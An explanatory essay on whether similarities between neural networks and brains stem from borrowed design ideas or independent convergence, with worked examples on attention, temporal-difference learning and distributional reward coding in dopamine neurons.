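# Design inspiration versus discovered convergence as evidence of functional similarity

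## How can a part of a neural network come to resemble a part of a mind or brain?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple calculating units joined by adjustable connections. It learns its abilities from examples, not from rules written by a programmer. Engineers have borrowed words and ideas for these networks from psychology and neuroscience since the 1940s, and neuroscientists have found activity in trained networks that resembles activity in animal brains. Both practices lead people to claim that some part of a network does what some part of a brain or mind does, but the grounds for the claim differ. In *design inspiration*, an engineer used a word or idea from either field when building the system, so a likeness is not very surprising. In *discovered convergence*, someone later finds a likeness that nobody built in and that the two systems did not get from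 a common source. Whether discovered convergence is the better evidence that two parts do the same job depends on what "the same job" means and on how much of the finished network its designers chose.

### What designers fix and what training finds

A single unit does very little. It takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a *weight* (the strength of that connection), adds up the products together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function $N$:

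$$y = N(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice of $N$ turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If a unit has inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and no constant, its total is −2 and its output is 0. If the second weight were 1 instead, the same inputs would give an output of 2. What a unit responds to therefore depends on its weights.

The units are arranged in *layers*, each of which takes its input from the layer before. The function $N$ must be nonlinear, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step, so extra layers would add nothing. Nonlinearity lets later layers build on earlier ones. In a network that processes images, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers might pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might combine these into faces or objects. The edge detectors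 form during training, without a programmer writing them.

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers and the network as a whole has no particular function, as *Superposition mechanism as a neural basis for understanding others* describes. The designers supply an *objective*, a measure of how well the outputs serve the task, such as the number of photographs given the wrong label. A learning rule then repeatedly makes small changes to the weights, over many examples, so that the network does better by that measure.

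*Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review, lists three things that designers specify: the objective, the learning rule and the *architecture*, meaning how many units there are and which connect to which. Designers also choose the training data. Training then finds the weights. Song, Yang and Wang (2016) observe in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* that this procedure specifies what the network should output but not how it should produce that output. Training can therefore produce something the designers did not plan.

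The division is less clear than it sounds, though. Designers can choose an architecture that forces every patch of an image through the same set of weights. Training then finds the values of those weights, but the finished network will process all patches alike whatever the training images contained, so it would be odd to say that training discovered this pattern.

### Doing the same job

Two parts of two systems have *functional similarity* if they play the same causal role in solving a problem, whatever they are made of. A bird's wing is made of bone, muscle and feathers, and an insect's wing is a thin, stiff membrane, but they are functionally similar because each pushes against the air and keeps the animal up. A hotel's wing has the same name but isn't functionally similar to either.

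"Function" can also mean whatever natural selection preserved a part for. The philosopher Paul Griffiths, in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation*, argues against treating this as the usual sense in biology, because much of the time biologists who speak of functions mean actual causal roles. The causal-role sense is also the one needed here, because it leaves a part's origin out of the definition. We can then ask whether the origin is *evidence* about the function without the definition having already settled the answer.

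What it takes to play the same causal role can be stated quite exactly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, do it by way of interventions, that is, deliberate changes to a part of a system. They ask when a physical system or network $L$ carries out a computation $H$, described at a higher level. Their condition is

$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

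Here $i$ is a change made to $L$, $\omega(i)$ is the matching change to $H$, and $\tau$ translates the states of $L$ into the states of $H$. If we alter a part of the network, let it run and translate the result, we should get what the computation gives when we alter its matching part. If a brain and a network both stand in this relation to the same computation, they share that computation, even though they are made of different materials.

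Their worked example is a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The circuit checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and then whether those two answers agree. A neural network can carry out the same computation without any single unit holding the answer to the first check. One unit computes $x_1 - x_2$ and its neighbour computes $x_2 - x_1$, with negative results set to zero. Both units are at zero if the inputs match, and one is above zero if they differ, so the pair together performs the first check. If both units are held at zero whatever the inputs, the rest of the network should behave as though the first two inputs had matched.

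Similar behaviour is therefore not enough to show functional similarity. The circuit has only sixteen possible inputs, so a stored table of sixteen answers would behave exactly as it does. But nothing in the table corresponds to the circuit's first check, so there is nothing to hold fixed in its place. Similar anatomy is not enough either. A trained network has the same wiring diagram as a network with the same architecture and random weights, but only the trained one can perform the task. A similar name is even weaker evidence, as the hotel example shows.

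Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, argue that how much detail a comparison between a network and a brain should keep depends on the ability one wants to explain. Nobody expects a drug that acts on a brain to act on a network, and no two animal brains are identical in every detail. These differences can be ignored if they don't affect the ability in question, such as recognising an object at a glance. The ability itself can be described coarsely or finely. A model that matches an animal's average accuracy over many pictures may not match its errors on individual pictures, and explaining those errors requires a more detailed model. Cao and Yamins also require that the model run, producing the behaviour when given new inputs of the kind the animal receives. A diagram of boxes and arrows can't do this, and trying to build a model that does can show that more of the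 internal detail matters than expected. A claim that a layer does what a brain area does is therefore incomplete until it specifies the task and the level of detail.

### Four histories

Some likenesses are only a *shared word*, which an engineer borrowed from psychology to name a new component. Today's language models have a mechanism called "attention", which raises the question of whether it has more than a name in common with human attention.

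A *built-in resemblance* exists because the designers put it there, knowingly or not, as when an aircraft designer copies the curve of a bird's wing. The most basic case in neural networks is the unit, which Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled on the nerve cell in 1943. Consistent with this, *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) finds that networks share basic properties with brains even before training. Cao and Yamins point out that the borrowing is direct, since neuroscientists who study vision use the formula given above to describe a neuron's firing rate, to a fair approximation, as a weighted sum of its inputs followed by a simple nonlinear step. The formula is a drastic simplification. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) stresses that real neurons have a rich chemistry and distinct working parts within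 the cell, whereas the artificial unit has only the weighted sum and the nonlinear step.

An *inherited resemblance* comes from a common source. A bird's wing and a human arm have the same arrangement of bones, one in the upper part and two in the lower, because birds and humans descend from an animal that had it. A network has no such ancestor, but it can be trained on data that humans made, and a network trained on human writing may pick up human habits. A network can also inherit traits from another network. In distillation, developers train a "student" network on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so agreement between the two is unsurprising.

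The remaining route is *discovered convergence*, as with the wings of birds and insects. Their last common ancestor had no wings, and nobody copied one from the other. The equivalent in a network would be a feature that the designers did not specify, that the training data did not contain ready-made, and that someone later recognised as similar to something seen in brain recordings.

Biologists have long had words for this contrast. In the glossary to his lectures of 1843, the anatomist Richard Owen defined a homologue as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and function". Owen wrote before Darwin and did not mention descent. Brigandt's *Homology* gives the modern definition, on which two structures are homologous if they derive from the same structure in a common ancestor. In convergent evolution, similar traits arise separately in different lineages, typically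 under similar selective pressure.

Owen also used the word *analogue* for a part that has the same function as a part in a different animal, and this term comes closest to functional similarity. Homologous parts can differ in function, as the human arm is homologous to the bird's wing but is no use for flying. Parts can also share a function without being homologous. Brigandt reports that the embryologist Karl Ernst von Baer refused to call the air tubes of insects the same organ as the windpipe of vertebrates because they develop differently, though both conduct air. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) asks whether the likeness of artificial networks to brains is a case of analogy rather than homology. Strictly, it cannot be homology, since no network descends from an animal. The wider term "inherited resemblance" covers resemblance from either common ancestry or common data.

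None of these histories is enough to establish what a part does. The aircraft wing was copied, for example, but it does hold the aircraft up. A history can only make it more or less likely that two parts do the same job, and how much it changes that likelihood still has to be worked out.

Real cases mix descent and convergence. A bat's wing and a bird's wing are homologous as forelimbs, with the same bones in the same order. As *wings* they are convergent, because the bat flies on skin stretched between its fingers, the bird flies on feathers, and their common ancestor did not fly. Whether the similarity comes from descent or convergence therefore depends on whether we are comparing the bones or the flying surfaces. Brigandt makes the general point that homology at one level of an organism need not match homology at another. Homologous structures can develop using non-homologous genes, and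 homologous genes can help build non-homologous structures.

Convolutional networks, the image-processing networks that researchers most often compare with the visual system, owe some of their architecture to studies of the visual cortex and get their weights from training. A resemblance to the visual system might therefore come from the design or the training. Because the source can differ from one feature to another, it is more useful to ask where a particular response pattern or connection scheme came from than to ask about the whole network.

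### Setting a network beside a brain

Researchers can sometimes tell by inspection whether a single feature of a network resembles one in a brain. To compare a whole layer of a network with a whole area of a brain, they usually rely on *neural predictivity*, which is how well the network's internal activity, after a fitted linear mapping, predicts recorded brain activity.

Researchers begin by presenting the same stimuli, usually pictures, to the network and the brain. From the network they record the activity of the units in some layer. From the brain they record the firing rates of single neurons, or a scanner's signal from small blocks of tissue called voxels. This yields two tables with one row per stimulus. Table $X$ has a column for each unit, and table $Y$ has a column for each neuron or voxel.

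There is no reason to expect column 17 of one table to match column 17 of the other. Neurons do not pair off neatly even between two monkeys, as Cao and Yamins note, and anyone who wants to compare the monkeys has to accept some transformation from one to the other. They propose to compare networks with brains on the same principle. In practice researchers predict each neuron from a weighted sum of many units. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025) uses a standard method, ridge regression, which looks for the table of weights $W$ that minimises

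$$\|Y - XW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

The first term grows with the gap between the predictions and the recordings, and the second grows with the size of the mapping's weights. The value of $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights, which makes the mapping less likely to fit noise in the data. The network's own weights don't change during the comparison. The mapping is linear so that it can realign the two sets of responses without doing much complicated processing of its own.

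Researchers then test the mapping on pictures they did not use to fit it. *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) took 1,000 pictures that every subject had seen, fitted the mapping on 800 of them and predicted the brain's responses to the other 200. Researchers often refine this method by dividing the pictures into several parts and using each part once as the test. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) uses ten parts, with both human brain scans and recordings from single neurons in macaques.

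The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means there is no linear relation between them. Since a neuron does not respond identically to the same picture twice, researchers often correct the score for variation that no model could predict. They then summarise the scores across neurons. For instance, *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) reports separate medians for 102 neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, 103 in the neighbouring area V2, and 211 in V4, further along the visual pathway.

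This kind of score can come from a similarity that the designers built in or from one that training produced. To tell these apart, researchers compare many networks. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they take models that differ in architecture, objective, training data or learning rule and see how the match with the brain changes.

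## What do a borrowed name and a borrowed idea tell us?

Renaming the parts of a program does not change how it runs. A procedure named UNDERSTAND would do the same thing if it were named BANANA. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), complained that his colleagues kept forgetting this. They gave procedures and data structures names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and people, starting with the programmers, came to believe because of the names that the programs had some understanding or some goals. He called these names "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a label that helps a programmer remember what a part is for. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, it becomes wishful when it describes what the programmer would like the part to do instead of what it does.

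McDermott's remedy was to give the part a meaningless name, which Lisp, a language many AI researchers then used, could generate on demand. He advised a researcher who had called a program's main loop UNDERSTAND to call it G0034 instead and see whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells another of his examples, in which a program stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the link becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott thought looked "much more dubious". The essay suggests replacing every suggestive word at once. That leaves a link between meaningless labels, and it is hard to see why it should concern happiness.

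Renaming removes only the confidence that came from the name. It doesn't show that G0034 fails to understand, and any real evidence that it does understand remains. McDermott wrote that the researcher begs the question "until proven innocent", which leaves open the possibility that the researcher could show the program does understand.

The habit McDermott described continued with later programs. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell finds it in the terms "neural network" and "deep learning". She notes that neural networks resemble the brain only loosely, and that people can usually apply what they learn to new situations, while the networks of the time often could not. She also quotes the lead researcher on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as saying that it "thought" late in a match that it would win. Mitchell grants that this may be shorthand among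 people who know better, but argues that it can shape how experts themselves think about their systems.

Mitchell also extends the complaint from programs to tests. Researchers had named one set of language tasks the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and by 2021 the best programs scored above the measured human level on it. This led to headlines that machines had overtaken people at understanding language. Mitchell objected that a program could score well by picking up statistical regularities in the questions, without having the skill named in the title. A wishful name is more misleading on a test than on a procedure, because a good score then looks like the independent evidence that McDermott wanted.

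More recent critics have turned to the vocabulary of language models. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coin "glosslighting" for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while its familiar associations still influence the audience. When challenged, the speaker can retreat to the technical sense. One of their examples is the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Its text leaves open whether the network is really reasoning, but its title states that the technique elicits reasoning. LaCroix and colleagues don't condemn every borrowed word. They accept that "agent" has a long-standing technical use in computer science, but they worry about people sliding between that use and the everyday one.

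Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object to calling the same intermediate text a "reasoning trace" or "thinking trace". They use the neutral label "derivational trace", much as McDermott used G0034. When the developers of the model DeepSeek R1 reported that it had written "aha" partway through a problem, some readers took this for a sudden realisation. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that a person's "aha" can mark a change of inner state, whereas the model starts its next step with only one more word of text. This reply is too quick, since one added word can change a good deal of the activity inside a network, but they are right that the word on the page is poor evidence of such a change. They also collect studies that checked whether the intermediate text leads logically to the answer, and they report that it often does not. McDermott's question about G0034 can't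 be answered without this kind of checking.

### The computation called attention

"Attention" is a good word on which to try the renaming test, because the original computation is short enough to write out in full.

Networks that translated text in 2014 usually had two parts. An encoder read the source sentence and compressed it into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. A fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one, and translations of long sentences suffered. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the encoder keep a separate list of numbers, which they called an annotation, for every source word. The decoder drew on all the annotations each time it produced a word.

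Suppose the network is translating "the red car" into French and has just produced "la". The next word should be "voiture". Each annotation in this system uses 2,000 numbers to describe a word together with its surroundings, but this example uses two. Let the annotation of "the" be (1, 0), that of "red" (0, 2) and that of "car" (4, 1).

The system first gives each source word a score:

$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j)$$

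Here $h_j$ is the annotation of source word $j$, $s_{i-1}$ is the state of the decoder just before it produces output word $i$, and $a$ is a small network that the developers trained together with the rest of the model. A high score means the source word matters for the next output word. Let the scores be 0 for "the", 1 for "red" and 3 for "car".

The system then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a formula called the softmax:

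$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The exponentials of 0, 1 and 3 are 1, 2.72 and 20.09, with a total of 23.80. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. Finally, the system takes the weighted average of the annotations:

$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

In the example this is 0.04 × (1, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 2) + 0.84 × (4, 1), or about (3.42, 1.07) with unrounded weights. This is close to the annotation of "car", and the decoder uses it, along with its own state and the previous word, to produce "voiture". Its state then changes, so the scores do too. If they become 0, 3 and 1, most of the weight moves to "red", the average becomes about (0.50, 1.80), and the decoder can produce "rouge".

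The trained network's weights often made linguistic sense. When translating "European Economic Area", the network skipped two words to put the most weight on "Area" as it wrote "zone", then moved back through "Economic" and "European" to write "économique européenne". When translating "the man", it spread weight over both words as it wrote "l'", which is useful because the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows.

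The new system also translated better. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 26.75 and the older design scored 17.82 when both had trained on sentences of up to fifty words. The weighted average may not explain the whole gap, because the new encoder also processed each sentence in both directions and was therefore larger. But the older system's scores fell steeply as sentences grew longer and the new one's did not, which we would expect if the weighted average had removed the bottleneck.

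### How it got its name

Bahdanau and colleagues used a recurrent neural network (RNN) and called their system RNNsearch. They referred to aligning in the title of their paper and to a "soft" search in the abstract, but used the word "attention" in neither. In the body, they remarked that the computation "intuitively" implements a mechanism of attention in the decoder.

Bahdanau later told the story in a message to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who made it public in December 2024. He first imagined two cursors moving through the two sentences. A memory of translation exercises at school, in which his eyes had gone back and forth between the English text and his own, helped him towards the final design. He called it RNNsearch, and Yoshua Bengio proposed the name "attention" in one of the last rounds of work on the paper.

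The test has an unusually clear result because the scores, the softmax and the average were already working under another name, and no number in the example above would change if Bengio had never suggested "attention". "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" also describes each weight as the probability that an output word translates a given source word, which is the traditional idea of alignment in machine translation. If "alignment" had stuck as the general name, probably no one would have set out to compare the operation with human attention. Bengio could have chosen the word whether or not the operation worked as human attention does, so his choice hardly changes the odds that it does.

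The school exercise is a better candidate for evidence than the borrowed name, because it did influence the design. But it mainly supplied the goal of selecting the part of the source that matters for the next word. The method for doing this came from elsewhere. A reader's eyes rest on one place at a time, whereas the softmax gives every word in the sentence at least a little weight, and the decoder receives a blend of them all.

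It is hard to say whether the operation resembles human attention in other ways, because it isn't settled what human attention is. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) points out that neuroscientists don't understand well how attention works at the level of single neurons. In top-down attention, signals from higher brain regions adjust the activity of sensory areas. In bottom-up attention, early sensory areas respond to something that stands out, which the paper suggests could be seen as a limited counterpart of the machine operation. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, applies the operation to a stored record of earlier input, so it has something in common with working memory and differs from top-down attention.

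Psychologists have tried a more direct comparison using the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* summarises a study in which Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan gave lists of colour words to language models. When the words and ink didn't match, GPT-4o was right on 91% of items in a list of five words, 57% in a list of ten and 15% in a list of forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate through twenty words, then fell to 24% at forty. The researchers found similar results with the later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. People are slower on mismatched words but stay accurate through long lists, and the researchers conclude that machine attention has fundamental limits compared with biological attention.

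That conclusion relies on the shared word "attention". The Stroop task tests whole systems, and a transformer contains much besides its attention operation, so when a model reads out the word instead of naming the colour, the failure could arise anywhere in it. *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tests with human results for comparison, also gives reason to doubt that the limit is fundamental. Across its models, accuracy on Stroop items dropped from 0.926 when word and colour matched to 0.555 when they did not, while people's accuracy dropped only from 0.976 to 0.925. The models' drop was larger by 0.32. Among models with at least 27 billion weights, however, the excess was only 0.089, and it appeared in four of nine. None of those nine made a false response in another test of self-control, where the human rate was 0.214. Anyone who attributes the Stroop failures to the attention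 operation itself would have to explain why the excess was so much smaller in larger models.

### Several inventors, one operation

Other engineers arrived at similar operations at about the same time. In 2014 Alex Graves and colleagues gave a network a memory that it read by taking a weighted average of the contents, and Jason Weston and colleagues built a system that answered questions by picking out stored sentences. Spiro counts five independent inventions of attention mechanisms in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026). Under a stricter rule that requires different fields of application and no shared authors, the count is four: language, images, video, and systems that combine several kinds of data.

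This is convergence in a modest sense. Several groups needed a network to draw selectively on a large store of information, and they settled on much the same method. The exact count is uncertain because it comes from a single researcher's catalogue, and groups without a common author still read each other's papers. But even if all five inventions were fully independent, they would show only that weighted retrieval is useful for a range of engineering tasks. All five systems are machines, so their similarity to one another can't show that any of them resembles human attention. Spiro compares attention mechanisms to camera eyes because both gather information selectively, but that analogy is loose enough to include a library catalogue.

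### Copying a mechanism

A borrowed idea can be much stronger evidence of functional similarity than a borrowed name. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* for deliberately taking ideas from the brain. They say neuroscience can suggest new algorithms and architectures, and can also validate existing ones, since an algorithm that is also found in the brain is a plausible component of a general intelligence.

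One example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari video games. It stored its recent experiences and trained repeatedly on random samples from them. The idea came from work on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that replays patterns of activity from recent experience, perhaps so that other areas can learn from them. If that theory is right, DQN's store and replay in the hippocampus have the same function, which is to allow repeated learning from a single experience. Copying would then have produced functional similarity on purpose, and the intention would be no reason to discount it.

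This is a good argument that copied parts can share a function with their originals, but not for counting the copy as evidence. We know that DQN replays its experience because its programmers wrote instructions for it to do so, which anyone can read. Finding a replay store in the finished system confirms that the programmers built what they intended. Calling it a discovered likeness between machine and brain would count one fact twice, as the reason for building the part and as a result. The same applies to whatever convolutional networks took from the visual cortex through the work of the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima.

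We can still learn something from the copy. An engineer can remove the store and see whether learning suffers, which tests what the store does in the machine. If learning suffers, replay is at least able to do the job proposed for it in the theory of the hippocampus, and the theory would be in doubt if replay failed this test. But finding out whether rats use replay for that purpose requires studying rats, because the machine would learn just as well from its store if the theory were wrong.

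An engineer can take a problem from the brain without taking the brain's solution to it. Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) rely on this distinction in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* to defend a computer memory they designed. They admit that neural theory inspired it, but say they took only the problem of how to store many patterns in limited space without mixing them up, and how to combine items so that they can be separated again. Their solution comes from the algebra of finite number systems, which has no biological content. They compare this to taking the problem of flight from birds while working out the jet engine from aerodynamics. Any likeness between their solution and the brain's would then be convergence.

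The distinction is sound, but their use of it shows how hard it is to maintain. They count three independent parties that need the same algebra. Two are theories of the mind, by the psychologist Gary Marcus and the philosopher Paul Thagard, and the paper itself supplies the algebra that Marcus left open. The third is a circuit in the hippocampus, and the claim that it performs this algebra comes from a companion article. An engineer who borrows a problem from neuroscience also usually borrows the neuroscientists' *description* of it, which may already favour certain solutions. For example, an engineer who accepts a description of memory as keeping patterns apart will build something that does that.

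Each case therefore requires a list of what the designers borrowed. Anything on the list was built in, but a similarity may be a discovery if it is not on the list and does not follow from anything on it.

### From conditioning to prediction errors

Such a list can be unusually precise for research on learning from reward, because the ideas passed between psychology, engineering and neuroscience in small, well-recorded steps.

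In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal comes to expect a reward or a shock after a signal. With a single signal, it reads

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

where $V$ is the outcome the animal expects, $r$ is the outcome it gets and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The difference $r - V$ is a prediction error. If the reward is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the animal expects nothing at first, its expectation rises to 0.1 after one trial and to 0.19 after the next, with each step smaller than the last. When several signals appear together, the rule adds up their predictions. It thereby explains why a rat that already expects a shock after a tone learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone. The shock is no longer a surprise, so there is no error to learn from.

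The rule treats a trial as a single event, and learning waits for the outcome. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a rule that works from moment to moment, called *temporal-difference learning*. Its prediction error is

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the total future reward the learner expects in its present situation, $r_{t+1}$ is any reward that arrives at the next moment, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. *Putting desire on a budget* describes the learner as comparing its previous prediction with what it has just received plus what it still expects. The learner then adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$.

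Suppose a tone has a value of 0.2 and is usually followed by a light with a value of 0.5. When the light appears, no reward has arrived yet, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the tone rises to 0.225. The learner has improved its prediction without receiving any reward, because the discounted value of the light is higher than the value of the tone. Over many trials, such updates move the expectation of a reward back in time to the earliest reliable sign of it.

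In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz was recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys. These cells lie deep in the midbrain and release dopamine over wide areas of the brain. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague connected the recordings to the theory in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). When a monkey received juice without warning, the cells fired a burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the cells fired in response to the signal instead of the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its usual rate at the moment the juice was due.

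The formula gives the same pattern. If the monkey fully expects a reward of 1 after the signal, and we ignore discounting, the error at the signal is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because the signal itself comes without warning. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and when it fails to arrive, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. Later models kept this feature. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes a model built to explain how animals discount delayed rewards, and the model's error signal also matches dopamine recordings from standard conditioning experiments.

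Sutton and Barto deliberately included the idea of learning from errors in prediction, since they knew the psychology of conditioning well and wanted to account for it. Psychologists had derived that idea from the behaviour of animals with dopamine neurons, so the algorithm could have inherited some resemblance to those neurons. But Sutton and Barto had no recordings of dopamine cells to copy, and they had another reason to like the method. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959, which was not modelled on an animal, had already improved its evaluation of one position by using its evaluation of a later one. The recordings could easily have failed to show the burst moving from the juice to the signal, or the dip at the exact time of a missing reward. These findings are therefore good evidence of functional similarity, although the two systems were never wholly separate.

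Now that the theory is established, researchers can easily build it into a model by accident. *Learning to select actions shapes recurrent dynamics in the corticostriatal system* fits a version of the temporal-difference rule to the choices of real animals, then gives the resulting value signals to a model network as input. This is a reasonable way to study how a circuit uses values, but nobody could later cite those signals in the network as an independent discovery of temporal-difference learning.

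### Distributional learning in games and in mice

Temporal-difference learning usually learns one number for each situation, the average reward to expect, so it assigns the same value to a sure reward of 5 and a coin toss between 0 and 10. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos, then at DeepMind, published a method that learns the full distribution of possible rewards. They called it *distributional reinforcement learning* and tested it on 57 Atari games. Its average score was 701% of a human player's, compared with 228% for the earlier DQN method. A few games with enormous scores inflate such averages, but the median also rose, from 79% to 178%.

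One way to learn a spread of rewards, which researchers developed soon afterwards, is to keep many predictions side by side and have them react unequally to good and bad news:

$$V_i \leftarrow V_i + \begin{cases} \alpha_i^{+}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i > 0 \\ \alpha_i^{-}\,\delta_i & \text{if } \delta_i \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the coin toss between 0 and 10, a predictor that learns three times as fast from good news as from bad news settles at 7.5. At that point, a win exceeds the prediction by 2.5 and counts triple, while a loss falls short by 7.5 and counts once, so the two adjustments cancel on average. A predictor with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and an unbiased one settles at 5. Together, the three predictions contain information about the spread of outcomes that the average leaves out.

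If dopamine neurons worked like this, the same reward could produce a burst of activity in some and a dip in others. A reward of 6 is better than expected for a neuron that predicts 2.5 and worse than expected for one that predicts 7.5. Under the older theory, all the cells share the prediction of 5, so all of them should respond to a reward of 6 as better than expected. Each cell has a *reversal point*, the size of reward at which its response changes from a dip to a burst. On the distributional theory, reversal points should vary between cells, and those with high reversal points should be the ones that respond more strongly to better-than-expected rewards than to worse-than-expected ones.

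Dabney and colleagues tested this in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020). They analysed recordings that Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard had already made from single dopamine neurons in mice. In one experiment, a mouse received a drop of liquid in one of seven sizes, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, and could not predict the size. In another, different odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a reward. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* reports that reversal points differed from cell to cell, as did the relative weight that cells gave to good and bad news. Cells that gave more weight to good news tended to have higher reversal points. The researchers could also use the whole set of responses to reconstruct the distribution of rewards that the mice had experienced.

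The link between a dopamine cell's bias and its reversal point is the evidence of convergence that counts here. A theory in which all cells share one prediction gives no reason to expect that link. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos developed their game-playing method to get better predictions and better play. As far as the record shows, no dopamine recording suggested it to them, and nobody had collected the recordings with it in mind. The fact that dopamine cells signal prediction errors adds no evidence of convergence, because the method inherited prediction error from temporal-difference learning. Variety among the cells is not very strong evidence by itself, because biological cells vary in most respects.

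*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports the same link in another part of the brain, for single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the front of the brain that takes part in decisions. These neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and from bad outcomes. This matters because the theory concerns learning, and the analysis of the mouse data had mostly examined responses after learning was done.

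The cause of the bias is somewhat uncertain. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* traces it to *normalisation*, a common operation in the brain that scales a neuron's response so that it flattens as the input grows. On a curve that flattens, a gain and a shortfall of equal size produce unequal responses. If the curves differ in shape from cell to cell, the biases will differ too. The population could still carry information about the spread of rewards, as in the machine. But the bias would lie in how the cells encode errors, whereas most theoretical work places it in the learning rates, so the two mechanisms might not match in detail.

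### What else dopamine might do

All of this assumes that dopamine neurons report errors in reward prediction, which is the leading account but has never been the only one. An older rival, the theory of *incentive salience*, holds that dopamine affects how strongly an animal acts on values it has already learned. *Putting desire on a budget* treats the two as compatible and tries to fit both into a temporal-difference framework, in which dopamine influences both how values are learned and how they are expressed. The two roles are hard to separate by only recording the cells, because a cue that predicts food both teaches a hungry animal and moves it to act.

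Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues made a more radical proposal in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). In their account, when something important happens, an animal learns by working backwards to the events that tended to come before it, and dopamine marks which events are worth explaining. They reported measurements in mice that conflict with the usual prediction-error model, including a dopamine response to unannounced drops of sugar water that grew with experience.

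Uchida's group answered in 2025, in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. They trained mice to expect a reward after an odour and then added extra rewards. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice's behavioural and dopamine responses to the odour weakened. When another odour signalled the extra rewards, the responses weakened much less. A temporal-difference model could explain both results so long as it represented the waiting time between trials properly, and the backward-looking model could not. However, if a modeller may choose how the animal represents its situation, temporal-difference learning can fit a wide range of results, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

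Other recent work casts doubt on the idea that dopamine sends the same signal to the whole brain. In 2025 Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported that dopamine in the rearmost part of the striatum, a large structure that receives much of the brain's dopamine, signals how far a mouse's action departed from its habits, regardless of the outcome's value. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* proposes that a single algorithm could produce different recordings across the striatum if one setting varied, the rate at which learned values fade. Where values fade, predictions stay below the actual rewards, so even a familiar reward keeps producing a positive error.

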